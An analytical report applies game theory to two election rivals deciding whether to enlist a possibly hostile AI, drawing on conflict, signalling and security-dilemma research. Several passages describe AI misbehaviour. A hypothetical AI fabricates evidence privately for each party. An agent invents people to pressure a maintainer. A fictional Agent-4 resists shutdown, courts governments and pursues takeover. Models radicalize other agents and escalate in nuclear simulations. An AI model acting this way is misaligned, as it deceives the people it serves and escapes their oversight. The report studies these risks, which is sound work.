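The underlying result comes from Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who compare rivals that choose at the same time with rivals that choose in turn. They find that taking turns makes peace easier if misperceptions are rare enough, and harder if they are common. If the second rival sees the first move accurately, the first gains nothing from aggression, but a false alarm leaves the first worse off for having shown restraint. In the running example, the dividing line is a false-alarm rate of g/d, or 12.5%.

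When the two sides choose at the same time, it is always possible that both will be aggressive only because each expects it of the other. That outcome disappears if they take turns, observe each other well and begin with enough trust, because the side that goes first can hold back and expect a normal rival to do the same.

Taking turns also has a benefit that the last table doesn't show. When factions choose without seeing each other's choice, a third of them enlist, most out of fear. A faction that has just seen its rival abstain doesn't have that fear. If the running example is extended to include this effect and the full spread of costs, both factions abstain in 81% of cases when the second sees the first's choice accurately, up from 44% when neither sees the other's. If the second faction mistakes abstention for enlistment 10% of the time, both abstain in 72% of cases, and if it does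 so 50% of the time, both abstain in 56%. This extension is not in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's chapter, and it assumes that the second faction never misses a real enlistment.

That assumption is the weak point, because a Red party that wants to be the only one to enlist the AI has a strong reason to hide that it has done so. If the Blues find out only after the election, the Reds can still win g.

### Fear or greed

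A person who strikes first may fear being struck or hope to gain. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi published a laboratory game in 2013 that helps separate these motives. *War or Peace?* (2017) used the game with 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students.

Two students each had 30 seconds to decide whether to click a red button. In the American version, each received $14 if neither clicked. Otherwise, the first to click received $12 and the other got nothing. Later clicks had no effect, so the other student could not retaliate. Each student played against an American, a Chinese and a Japanese opponent, knowing only the opponent's nationality. The researchers paired the decisions afterwards to work out the payments.

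Clicking never earned more than mutual restraint, so a player who trusted the opponent had no financial reason to do it. Fear could make clicking sensible, because a player who is as quick as the opponent does better by clicking once the chance that the opponent will click exceeds 25%. On average, students in all three countries expected more clicking than that, even from their compatriots. The Americans, for example, expected about half of their opponents to click.

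Chinese students struck Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than they struck fellow Chinese, and struck Americans 12 points more often. Japanese students struck Chinese opponents 25 points more often than they struck fellow Japanese, and struck Americans 11 points more often. American students struck all three nationalities at about the same rate.

The researchers then let everyone who had clicked switch to a blue button, which would leave both players with $12. A frightened player could switch and still be safe, while a player who wanted to hurt the opponent would stay with red. Most switched, in every country and against every nationality. Only 15% of all Chinese students stayed with red against a Japanese opponent, and 24% of all Japanese students did so against a Chinese one. Students also said they would be unlikely to click if the opponent had no button, though that question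 was hypothetical and they may have been embarrassed to give a hostile answer.

A second experiment tested whether attitudes towards China affected the decision to strike. The researchers randomly assigned 127 American adults to watch one of two CNN interviews. The former treasury secretary Hank Paulson presented economic ties with China fairly positively, while the former banker Peter Kiernan presented them as much more competitive. People who watched Kiernan struck Chinese opponents 13 percentage points more often than Japanese ones. Among those who watched Paulson, the gap was 3 points. The difference between these gaps fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

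The Kiernan interview also made people angrier about China's rise, and the analysis linked the extra strikes to this anger. The interview did not clearly reduce their trust in China. These results are somewhat at odds with the researchers' conclusion that the strikes were mainly defensive. People may strike first out of fear and still be more willing to strike someone they resent.

These experiments support the idea that fear alone can make people strike first. They can't show how many factions would enlist an AI out of ambition, because the game offers no prize for being the only one to strike, and the Reds do hope for such a prize. The experiments also tested individuals, and *War or Peace?* cites earlier research in which groups competed harder than individuals did. A campaign committee might therefore strike sooner than its members would alone.

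### The argument over racing to superintelligence

The closest current evidence is the debate over whether the United States should race China to superintelligence. It shows how people reason about moving first when the AI itself might be dangerous, but it doesn't show whether their reasoning is right.

People who favor racing worry about what a rival could do with a decisive lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. He also thought that moving fast could make the technology safer, because a country with a "healthy lead" could give up some of it at the critical moment to work on safety, while a country that was barely ahead could not. The American Enterprise Institute, which Roussel and colleagues quote, made a related argument against a one-sided pause. It warned that a pause would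 "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give a clear example of why a government might do it. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one, which they expect to end in either lost control or Chinese dominance. If they consider those outcomes equally bad, building is the smaller risk. A Red party that fears an AI-assisted Blue government more than it fears the AI would reason the same way.

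Katzke and Futerman reply that the assumption behind the race is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence could overwhelm the armies of the great powers, losing control of it would be just as devastating. Gaining such a large military advantage would probably require AI to improve very quickly, leaving little time to work out how to control it. A race would shorten that time further and might provoke a rival to attack the project. Even a government that kept control of the AI would hold so much power over its own citizens that its democracy might not survive.

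Since they see the race as a trust dilemma, like Rousseau's stag hunt, they conclude that checks on compliance need not be perfect. Under their payoffs, which are illustrative rather than measured, a state would hold back until it thought the chance of its rival racing was about 89%. The Red party with a c of 3 stops holding back at 28.6% when it has to choose without seeing its rival's choice. The two thresholds differ almost entirely because of how much each side is assumed to lose when both go ahead. Someone who accepts the argument's logic could therefore still race if they expected a smaller loss.

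Another objection is that the lead may not last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country gains very little by giving up safety rules for speed, and one that waits has less to fear from falling behind. But past gaps may be a poor guide if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, the situation that most worries supporters of racing.

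*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also doubts that the leader would use its advantage as Aschenbrenner hoped. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It would also have to care enough about safety to slow down, and the paper finds little evidence of that in the Trump administration. The paper adds that China does not yet appear to be racing, but might start if it believed the United States was.

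In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level, because a small burst of speed can decide the winner. Holding back alone is also risky in the model. A leading state can pause because it fears catastrophe, while the state behind it races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

The Reds and the Blues are nearly level too, and their contest ends in six weeks. An advantage that lasts only a few months is enough to win the election, so Abiri's objection has much less force for them. The danger of losing control also applies to them, because a party that wins with the AI's help will still have the AI inside its computers when it takes office.

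## How the AI or hawks within a faction can inflame the fear

Hawks in the Red party may want to enlist the AI because they think beating the Blues is worth almost any risk. The AI presumably wants to be enlisted too, if its aims are what the Reds' advisers suspect. Neither can force the Red leaders to do anything, but both can try to persuade them.

### A hawk who can only talk

*The Hobbesian Trap* and its companion article, *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012), add an "extremist" to the conflict game. The extremist wants one side to be aggressive, and everybody knows this. He also knows how reluctant that side's leaders are. His only power is to decide whether to make a public statement before the two sides choose. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Ariel Sharon, whose symbolic visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000 helped spark the Second Intifada.

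The Red inciter could be a former minister with a weekly radio programme. He still has friends at headquarters, so he knows c, the leaders' cost of enlisting the AI. He wants the Reds to enlist it and the Blues to abstain, because then the Reds would probably win. Since everybody knows his views, people ought to learn nothing new from a broadcast about Blue treachery.

But the broadcast also hurts him, because it makes the Blues more likely to enlist the AI, so he makes it only if it changes what the Reds do. If the Red leaders are going to enlist the AI anyway, he keeps quiet and hopes that the Blues stay calm. He also keeps quiet if the leaders fear the AI so much that nothing would persuade them to enlist it. He speaks only when the leaders would enlist the AI if they expected the Blues to, but not otherwise.

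The Blues can work this out, so when they hear the broadcast, they conclude that the Reds are about to enlist the AI, and every Blue party except a committed abstainer enlists it too. In the running example, that is 80% of Blue parties, and a Red party facing such a rival will enlist if its cost is below 6.6. The Blues were therefore right about the Reds, even if the former minister made up every claim about the Blues.

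The former minister's silence also alarms the Blues. If he says nothing about them that week, they learn that the Red leaders are not in the middle group, which contains many of the Reds who would have abstained without him. The remaining Reds are either eager or immovable, and the Blues now put the chance that the Reds will enlist at 57%. Baliga and Sjöström compare his silence to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is that a dog didn't bark. After a silent week, Blue parties with costs below 4.98 enlist, and fear of them leads Red parties with costs below 4.49 to enlist too. So he speaks when the Reds' cost is between about 4.49 and 6.6.

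The next table applies Baliga and Sjöström's formulas to the running example.

| | How often | Reds enlist | Blues enlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| He speaks | 21% | 100% | 80% |
| He stays silent | 79% | 57% | 50% |
| Overall | 100% | 66% | 56% |
| Without him | | 33% | 33% |

With the former minister's broadcasts, both parties abstain in 17% of cases, down from 44% without them, and both enlist the AI in 39%, up from 11%. Everyone in both parties is worse off, including the Reds who agree with him. A Red leader with a cost of 0.5 would enlist the AI either way, but the broadcasts make the Blues so much more likely to enlist it that the leader's average expected gain falls from 0.17 to almost nothing. The former minister benefits only if the Reds' cost is between 3.33 and 6.6, about a third of the time.

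A second inciter, in the Blue party, would further reduce the chance of joint abstention, to 13%. But Baliga and Sjöström show that in other cases a second inciter can make peace more likely, because each inciter's choice to speak or stay silent reveals something about his own side.

The inciter's power also depends on each side wanting to match the other. If it were so dangerous for both sides to enlist the AI that each would back down when it expected the other to go ahead, as in the game of chicken, the former minister could achieve nothing by speaking. A well-known pacifist, however, could make the Blues bolder by holding a peace rally that showed the Reds were about to back down.

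### Why the parties don't ignore him

The historian David Fromkin argued that terrorists win only if their targets respond as the terrorists want, and that the targets can always refuse. The Reds and the Blues could likewise treat the broadcasts as noise. If both did, enlistment would fall back to 33%, and neither would have a reason to start listening again. But one party can't do this alone. While the Blues react to the broadcasts, a Red party with a cost of 5 that ignores them will be left without help four times out of five.

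A broadcast also gives the parties an unusually good opportunity for peace, because it reveals that the Red leaders are not committed enlisters. If both sides could agree that evening to trust each other, the Reds would abstain, and so would the nine in ten Blue parties that are not committed enlisters.

Baliga and Sjöström see several obstacles to such an agreement. The Reds might suspect that a Blue party proposing it was a committed enlister setting a trap. Although talk between rivals can reduce conflict under some conditions, the Reds would learn nothing from this proposal about what the Blues meant to do, because every kind of Blue party wants the Reds to abstain.

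The other obstacle is domestic: a leader who does not respond to a provocation may look weak. Baliga and Sjöström attribute Jimmy Carter's defeat in the 1980 presidential election partly to his failure to deal effectively with the Iranian hostage crisis. In their model, a leader gets a reward for acting aggressively after a provocation. If the Blue leaders in the running example get a reward of 1 for enlisting the AI after a broadcast, the chance that both parties abstain falls from 17% to 12%. If the reward is large enough and costs vary more widely than in the example, the two sides can't ignore the inciter even if both would like to.

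### Leaders who lose office for looking weak

Leaders can worry about looking weak even when no one incites them. In *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict* (Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, 2011), each leader wants to stay in office, and supporters back a leader who did what they would have done themselves. The result depends on how much support the leader needs.

A dictator can stay in office without supporters' backing, so the conflict game is unchanged. In a full democracy the leader needs the backing of the typical supporter, who wants the leader to match the rival's choice. This leader loses office for enlisting the AI when the rival abstained, or for abstaining when the rival enlisted it.

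In what Baliga and Sjöström call a "limited democracy", a leader needs the support of a small but not negligible share of followers to stay in office. If committed enlisters outnumber committed abstainers, there can be enough of them to keep a leader in office after a needless act of aggression. The committed abstainers are too few to save a leader who held back when the rival did not, so the leader loses office only for looking weak.

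Suppose holding office is worth 1 on the running example's scale, and party members are keener on the AI than their leaders are, so all three kinds of leader can exist. The table shows the share of leaders who would enlist the AI at different levels of suspicion. The figures come from a new application of the published payoffs.

| Chance that the rival enlists | Leader can't lose office | Loses office only for looking weak | Loses office for not matching the rival |
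|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 66% | 74% | 72% |

When both parties have the same kind of leader, these differences build on each other. Enlistment settles at 33% for leaders who can't lose office, zero for those who must match their rival, and 50% for those who lose office only for looking weak. If office is worth 2 instead of 1 to this last group, they all enlist, because the loss from being caught without the AI is then so large that no committed abstainers remain.

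The historical record broadly fits. Baliga and colleagues classified countries by regime and looked at military disputes from 1816 to 2000. A pair of limited democracies was more likely to be in a dispute than any other pair, and not only because such countries were often changing regimes. Full democracies became aggressive faster than other regimes as their surroundings grew more hostile, consistent with the last column of the table. These are correlations between states, and limited and full democracies differ in many other ways.

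Secrecy may push party leaders towards the worst of these cases. Red members might be furious that their leaders enlisted the AI when the Blues had abstained, but they can punish this only if they find out, whereas they will certainly know if the Reds lose the election. Leaders who are formally answerable both for enlisting the AI needlessly and for looking weak could then act as if only looking weak mattered.

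### When the AI does the inciting

The former minister wants the Reds to enlist the AI and the Blues to abstain. A hostile AI would probably want both parties to enlist it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, that preference would leave the AI with no influence, even though it sounds more dangerous than the minister's.

The parties learn from the former minister's broadcasts only because he sometimes prefers to stay silent. An AI that wanted both parties to enlist it would never prefer silence, so it would issue the same warning every week. The parties would learn nothing from it, and enlistment would stay at 33%. Baliga and Sjöström prove this for the opposite kind of speaker, a pacifist who wants both sides to hold back. He would call for peace whatever he knew, so his message has no effect when each side wants to match the other. Extending the result to an AI is an inference, but the reasoning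 is the same.

People may be less discerning than this. In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) had an informed third party send a public message to two players in a laboratory conflict. The third parties did not use their messages strategically. Even so, hawkish messages made hawkish choices more likely and dovish messages made them less likely, largely regardless of what the third party stood to gain. Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the message worked as a focal point, Schelling's term for something that helps people guess what others will do. If so, an AI might inflame both parties even if everyone knew why it was doing so, and a pacifist might be able to calm them in the same way.

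The argument that the AI would be powerless also assumes that both parties are sure what it wants, when they only have suspicions. Suppose the Reds think that the AI is either honest, and will say truthfully whether the Blues have enlisted it, or hostile, and will always say that they have. The chance that it is hostile then works like a warning's false-alarm rate. A Red party with a cost of 4 and an initial 33% suspicion of the Blues will act on the warning even if it thinks the AI is more likely hostile than honest, as long as it is less than two-thirds sure that the AI is hostile.

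The former minister also has to speak in public, because he influences the Reds by frightening the Blues. An AI that advised both parties could speak to each in private and show them different evidence. The Reds might see activity logs that seemed to come from Blue headquarters, while the Blues saw a Red memo. If both parties fully believed the evidence, all but the committed abstainers would enlist the AI. Both parties would then enlist it in 64% of cases and both would abstain in only 4%, so a liar trusted by both sides would do more damage than the former minister.

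The lie would also be hard to discover afterwards. Once both parties had enlisted the AI, each would eventually learn that the other had done the same, as the AI had warned. Neither would have much reason to suspect that the warning had been false when it was given. They could find out by comparing what each had been told and when, but by then they would barely be speaking to each other.

An AI would know more than the former minister, who knows only the Reds' cost. If it had spent months checking both parties' spelling, it could have a good idea of how nervous each one was, and so how much evidence to supply. A party with a cost of 5 needs to believe there is a 57% chance that its rival has enlisted the AI, and a party with a cost of 6 needs to believe the chance is 71%. The AI could also invent witnesses. In the British test that went wrong in July 2026, an agent invented several people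 to pressure a software maintainer. The same trick could fool a Red committee that was waiting for independent confirmation of a rumour.

But an outsider who wants to be enlisted does not need to lie. Baliga and Sjöström retell Thucydides' account of how Corcyra, a city with no allies, sought Athens' help in fighting Corinth, an ally of Sparta. The decisive argument its diplomats made was that war between Athens and Sparta was coming anyway, so Athens should prepare for it with Corcyra's help. Athens took Corcyra's side. Meanwhile the Corinthians scolded the Spartans for waiting to be attacked. The war did come. An AI could similarly tell the Reds that it cannot promise to be trustworthy, but that the contest is coming and they will want it on their side.

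Existing suspicions are probably the easiest to inflame. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI agent tried to push another, which was playing a human character, towards more extreme beliefs. It reports that the persuader succeeded more when it built on beliefs the target already held, and that the change spread to related attitudes. Because the targets were not people, this is weak evidence about a Red committee. It is more direct evidence about the software agents that might be preparing the committee's briefings.

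On balance, the inciter result is stronger if both parties find the AI somewhat credible than if they treat it as a known enemy. People who consult an AI every day and usually get good answers will probably find it somewhat credible.

### A scenario in which an AI appeals to governments

The most detailed published account of an AI courting rival factions is a fictional scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which is a variation on the group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*. In the story, American officials conclude that Agent-4, the most capable AI of a company called OpenBrain, probably has aims opposed to its makers' aims, and the president orders its shutdown. But by November 2027, any government with enough computing power can run a copy.

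Agent-4 then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It says the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It concedes they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues they should trust the Americans even less, because the United States could have superintelligence within a year and every other country would become a client state. It says that with its help they could keep up for a while and press the Americans to stop, and that they could watch everything it did and switch it off. It warns that countries that decline will fall behind those that accept. To leaders who might be tempted, it mentions ways to use it for their own political gain.

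This is close to the Reds' problem, with governments in place of parties. Agent-4 only has to seem less dangerous than a rival, rather than safe, and to make each government expect others to accept.

The United States responds by publicly condemning any government that runs Agent-4, expelling its diplomats and imposing wide trade restrictions. Governments that refuse Agent-4 can share 15% of American AI computing power through a "Sovereign Compute Fund" and use Elara-3, a strong American model, instead. In return, they must let American inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4, and the United States opens its own centres to inspection. The closest allies also get votes on some of the most important decisions about American AI.

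Those allies, who include Britain, Japan, Germany and France, accept quickly, as do some other countries. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. They think the fund would leave them dependent on the United States, which has not promised them access to later models, whereas Agent-4 would run on their own machines. They begin cautiously by giving Agent-4 low-stakes tasks.

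The caution does not last. Agent-4 helps criminal groups, and governments then come to rely on it to fight crime. It also uses online bots to spread hostility to the United States. As tension grows, frightened leaders let it aim their drones and missiles. In December, Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if American AI development continues. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner, Deep-2, still put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and much of that chance depends on turning people against each other.

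Elara-3 recognises that the two hostile AIs are behind many of the threats, and on its advice the United States strikes back at Iran's drones but goes no further. Without a wider war to exploit, the hostile AIs negotiate. Governments sign a treaty limiting AI, while a secret agreement between the AIs gives the hostile pair three-quarters of outer space. American leaders know about the secret agreement, but the governments that hosted Agent-4 do not.

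Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group that wrote the scenario, finds its course of events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. The lead author finds it hard to say whether the final deal would hold, and chose the version in which it does largely because it was easier to work out. He also admits he is more hopeful than his colleagues about making AI safe, and thinks it highly uncertain whether the inspectors could recognise Agent-4.

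The story suggests how abstaining could gradually turn into enlisting, though a story can't show how many governments would accept such an offer. None of the governments that refused the American terms decided at the start to hand over its weapons. They began with minor tasks, and each later step looked reasonable because the world had become more frightening, partly through Agent-4's own efforts.

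### How today's models advise in a crisis

An AI could unintentionally inflame a rivalry by giving aggressive advice. Researchers have tested this with language models in simulated crises, mostly nuclear ones. In an early study described by Stanford HAI, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models asked to advise named countries in 151 situations written by experts. In the 76 situations about escalation, the answers could recommend restraint, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike. Nearly all of these were threats, and fewer than 2% of each model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons.

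In otherwise identical situations, an average of 31% of the models' recommendations to North Korea were nuclear, compared with 10% of those to the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, but rivals who consult the same model about the same quarrel may get different advice because of their reputations. If the Blues are known for dirty tricks, a model might give them more aggressive advice than it gives the Reds, and the Blues would confirm their reputation by following it.

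It is unclear which countries get more aggressive advice from the models. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. In the newer benchmark, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations. The two studies measured slightly different things, so both could be right.

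Frightening language had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The added sentences increased nuclear recommendations by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and about 4 points each for OpenAI's and GLM, another Chinese model. They had no significant effect on the other five models.

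Models seem more aggressive when they play the leaders themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival heads of nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, so these moves more often led to further escalation. The models could make eight kinds of concession, from a token gesture to surrender, but never made any.

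In one game against a copy of itself, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 observed that the two sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral, then escalated massively anyway. It reasoned that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." Van Evera's knowing spiral and a politician's fear of looking weak work in much the same way.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its typical peak was 900 in those games and 175 in games without a deadline. It won 75% of the games with a deadline and lost all of the others. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so they may not fully explain the difference. Still, an AI that a party found cautious in a quiet year may be less cautious six weeks before an election.

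These results may be weak evidence about crises that people control. A critique in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that games between models are useful for studying models, while real wargames exist to study how humans think. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, conclude from their own wargame with AI players that nobody yet knows why the models escalate. The answer format also affects the results. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in arms-control questions, they did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on conditions. A faction willing to cooperate on conditions would do the same, but the original choice between cooperating and refusing had hidden this response.

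For a party with hawks in it, the models' inconsistency may matter more than their average aggressiveness. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. A Red hawk who wanted the party to act could therefore ask a model the same question five times and bring the committee only the most alarming answer. The committee would think it was getting a second opinion, but that opinion would mostly be the hawk's own. The committee could protect itself by asking to see all five answers.

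## Reassurance through messages and costly restraint

The Red committee has listened to rumours, hawks and possibly the AI itself, but it hasn't asked the Blues anything. Someone could ring Blue headquarters and ask whether the party is using the AI, but the Blues would say no either way.

### Why everyone wants to sound peaceful

In the conflict game, every faction is better off if its rival abstains. A conditional Blue party wants the Reds to abstain so that it can safely abstain too. A committed enlister wants them to abstain so that it can be the only side with the AI. Even a committed abstainer would rather not face a rival that has the AI. All three would therefore give the Reds the same reassuring answer, and the Reds would learn nothing from it.

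Game theorists call such messages "cheap talk" because sending them doesn't in itself change anyone's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström also count arms-control treaties as cheap talk when no court can enforce them. A signed pact between the Reds and the Blues would be cheap talk too if neither could detect a breach.

Before both world wars, Britain tried to limit its naval rivalry with Germany by talking. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year. The offer was sincere, but Germany rejected it. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. Baliga and Sjöström describe this as an insincere show of peace, since he was signing treaties he did not intend to respect. The British knew they couldn't properly assess his strength and thought trusting him was worth the risk.

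Rivals sometimes also have a reason to sound hostile. In an article comparing reassurance with coercive bargaining, Yoder observes that states haggling over a disputed asset exaggerate the conflict between their goals to get better terms. If the Reds and the Blues were also negotiating over a budget, each would have reasons to sound both friendlier and more hostile than it was.

### How harsh words can help

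Cheap talk can still be informative because, besides wanting a peaceful rival, conditional factions want to know what the rival will do so that they can match it. A committed enlister has no use for this information, since it will enlist the AI anyway. Baliga and Sjöström use this difference to construct an equilibrium in which different factions send different messages.

Each party makes one public statement, either conciliatory or harsh, at the same time as its rival. The parties fall into three groups according to their cost of enlisting:

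- **Very tough** parties have the lowest costs and include all the committed enlisters. They make conciliatory statements and then enlist the AI whatever their rival has said.
- **Fairly tough** parties have slightly higher costs. They would abstain if they were sure of their rival, but they dislike taking chances. They make harsh statements.
- **Peaceable** parties have the highest costs. They make conciliatory statements and mean them.

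If both parties make conciliatory statements, the peaceable ones abstain and the very tough ones enlist. If one statement is harsh and the other conciliatory, both parties enlist. If both are harsh, both parties abstain. A committed enlister would never make a harsh statement, because a friendly one is a better disguise, so two harsh statements prove that neither party is a committed enlister. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms-control talks with it.

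Conciliatory statements from both sides reassure peaceable parties because fairly tough parties would have made harsh ones. Fear of committed enlisters normally leads slightly more reluctant parties to enlist the AI too, which frightens parties that are more reluctant still. Ruling out the fairly tough parties breaks this chain, so the fear doesn't spread to the peaceable ones.

How much this helps depends on how rare committed enlisters are. Baliga and Sjöström assume that there are no committed abstainers, so the running example uses the earlier values for that case. The loss from abstaining alone, d, is 11, and costs are spread evenly up to 10. With these values, everyone enlists the AI if there is no talk. The next table shows the solutions to their equations for three values of g, the gain from enlisting alone.

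| Committed enlisters | Peaceable parties | Both abstain without talk | Both abstain with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0% | 82% |
| 1% | 76% | 0% | 58% |
| 10% | no solution | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, a very tough party deceives a peaceable one in another 30% of cases. In the last row, committed enlisters are so common that the parties can't sort themselves this way.

The sorting is also fragile. In the middle row, a fairly tough party gains at most about 0.014 by being harsh rather than pretending to be friendly, on a scale where a party caught without the AI loses 11. A leader who disliked looking like a warmonger would readily give up that gain, and if enough leaders did so, conciliatory statements would no longer be informative.

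### A test in Birmingham

People seem to benefit much more from talking than this theory suggests. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the arms-race version of the game in a laboratory with 160 participants at the University of Birmingham. Each played once for money against an anonymous partner, choosing between options neutrally labeled X and Y, where X stood for building weapons.

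Under the instructions, one player in ten had a cost so low that X was always the better choice. Another four in ten had a cost just high enough that they preferred Y if their partner chose it too. The rest had a high cost, for which Khan tested two values. Standard theory predicts that fear will spread to everyone at the lower value, but that mutual restraint is also possible at the higher one. Half the pairs in each condition could exchange free-form messages before choosing.

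| | Chose X without messages | Chose X with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint possible in theory | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Everyone arms in theory | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Messages reduced aggression by more than 85% in both conditions. The difference between 22 and 26 was not statistically significant, and Khan suggests that participants may not have followed the long chain of reasoning about what others think others will do.

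Information alone probably doesn't explain the drop. If the players' types followed the instructions, each group of 40 included four people who would earn more from X whatever their partner did. Only three people in each messaging group chose X, so at least one of the four must have given up money, presumably to keep a promise or to be decent to a partner who had been friendly. Those who chose Y instead earned £1 less if their partner also chose Y. A party leader who expected to lose an election by keeping a promise might be more willing to break it.

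### Doubts that talk doesn't reach

Baliga and Sjöström say talk won't help much when a warning system is faulty or when moving first brings a large advantage. If the Reds enlist the AI because they wrongly believe they have caught the Blues using it, an earlier exchange of friendly statements won't correct the mistake. In the second case, a party wants to enlist even if it expects its rival to abstain. With an election in six weeks, the Reds and the Blues may have both problems.

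A third difficulty arises when rivals are unsure about the weapon rather than about each other. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013), two countries each have good but imperfect information about whether military technology favours attack. If it does, each should arm whatever the other does; if it doesn't, each would rather cooperate as long as the other does. A country with alarming evidence arms. A country with slightly better news arms too, because it worries that its rival's news was worse, and the same worry leads countries with still better news to arm. Both therefore arm even when each is certain that cooperation would be best for both and that the other knows this, because they are not certain at every further level of what each knows about the other's knowledge.

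Talking often doesn't stop these countries from arming. If only one of them can speak, and it has a limited number of possible messages, talking doesn't change the outcome. Acharya and Ramsay also find conditions under which two-way talk fails when each side has two possible messages, though they have no general result for two-way talk. Their model assumes that arming is fairly safe for a country unsure of its rival, and that restraint is risky.

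Statements of peaceful intentions may not reassure the Reds and the Blues, because both are judging the same AI. Suppose the Reds trust the Blues' motives but suspect that Blue advisers have seen the AI demonstrate that it can swing an election on its own. Even a sincere Blue statement of peaceful intentions wouldn't address this worry, because the Reds would want to know what the advisers had seen.

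### Steps that a hostile rival would refuse

In his 2005 book on trust, Andrew Kydd proposes that two sides that distrust each other take a risk instead of just talking. They first cooperate on a matter of limited importance and, if that goes well, cooperate on the main one. The first step is a costly signal if a hostile side would find it too risky to imitate.

In Yoder and Haynes's (2020) model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, a benign side prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of its rival, and a hostile side prefers the reverse. In this report, cooperating means abstaining from the AI, so a benign side resembles a conditional faction and a hostile one resembles a committed enlister.

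| | Rival cooperates | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign side cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Benign side doesn't** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hostile side cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Hostile side doesn't** | 2 | 0 |

Let t be trust, the chance that the rival is benign. If there were only one round and only benign rivals cooperated, a benign side would expect 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1, from cooperating and t from refusing. It would cooperate only if t was at least one half, so when trust is lower, the two sides need a first step before they can cooperate.

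Let s be the size of that step as a share of the main stakes, so every payoff in the table is multiplied by s. Suppose benign sides take the step, hostile ones refuse, and both sides know this.

A benign side that takes the step expects s(3t − 1) from it. If the rival turns out to be benign, the two then cooperate on the main matter, which is worth another 2t on average. If the benign side refuses, it expects only st, because its rival will take it for an enemy afterwards. Taking the step is better as long as

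s ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

A hostile side that refuses expects 2st from exploiting a benign rival at once, and nothing later. If it pretends to be benign, it expects s(2t − 1) from the first step and then 2t from betraying its rival when the stakes are higher. It prefers to refuse as long as

s ≥ 2t.

A first step between these limits therefore shows which sides are benign.

| Trust, t | Smallest step that works | Largest step that works |
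|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

At 20% trust, a step worth half the main stakes distinguishes a benign side from a hostile one. A benign side will take the step because it expects 0.2 from taking it and 0.1 from refusing, while a hostile side will refuse because its expected payoffs are reversed. If the step is worth only 0.3 of the main stakes, a hostile side will take it too, to win trust that it can abuse later. If the step is worth 0.8 of the main stakes, even a benign side will refuse.

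Kydd claimed that benign states can always find a suitable signal, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with." The formulas support this, because the upper limit on the signal's size is above the lower limit whenever there is any trust. But the gap between the limits shrinks roughly with the square of trust. At 5% trust, a step worth 10.5% of the main stakes works, while 9% is too little and 12% is too much. Two parties that could not agree on what an election was worth to the nearest million pounds would have little hope of choosing a step of the right size, especially as each would have to guess how much the other trusted it.

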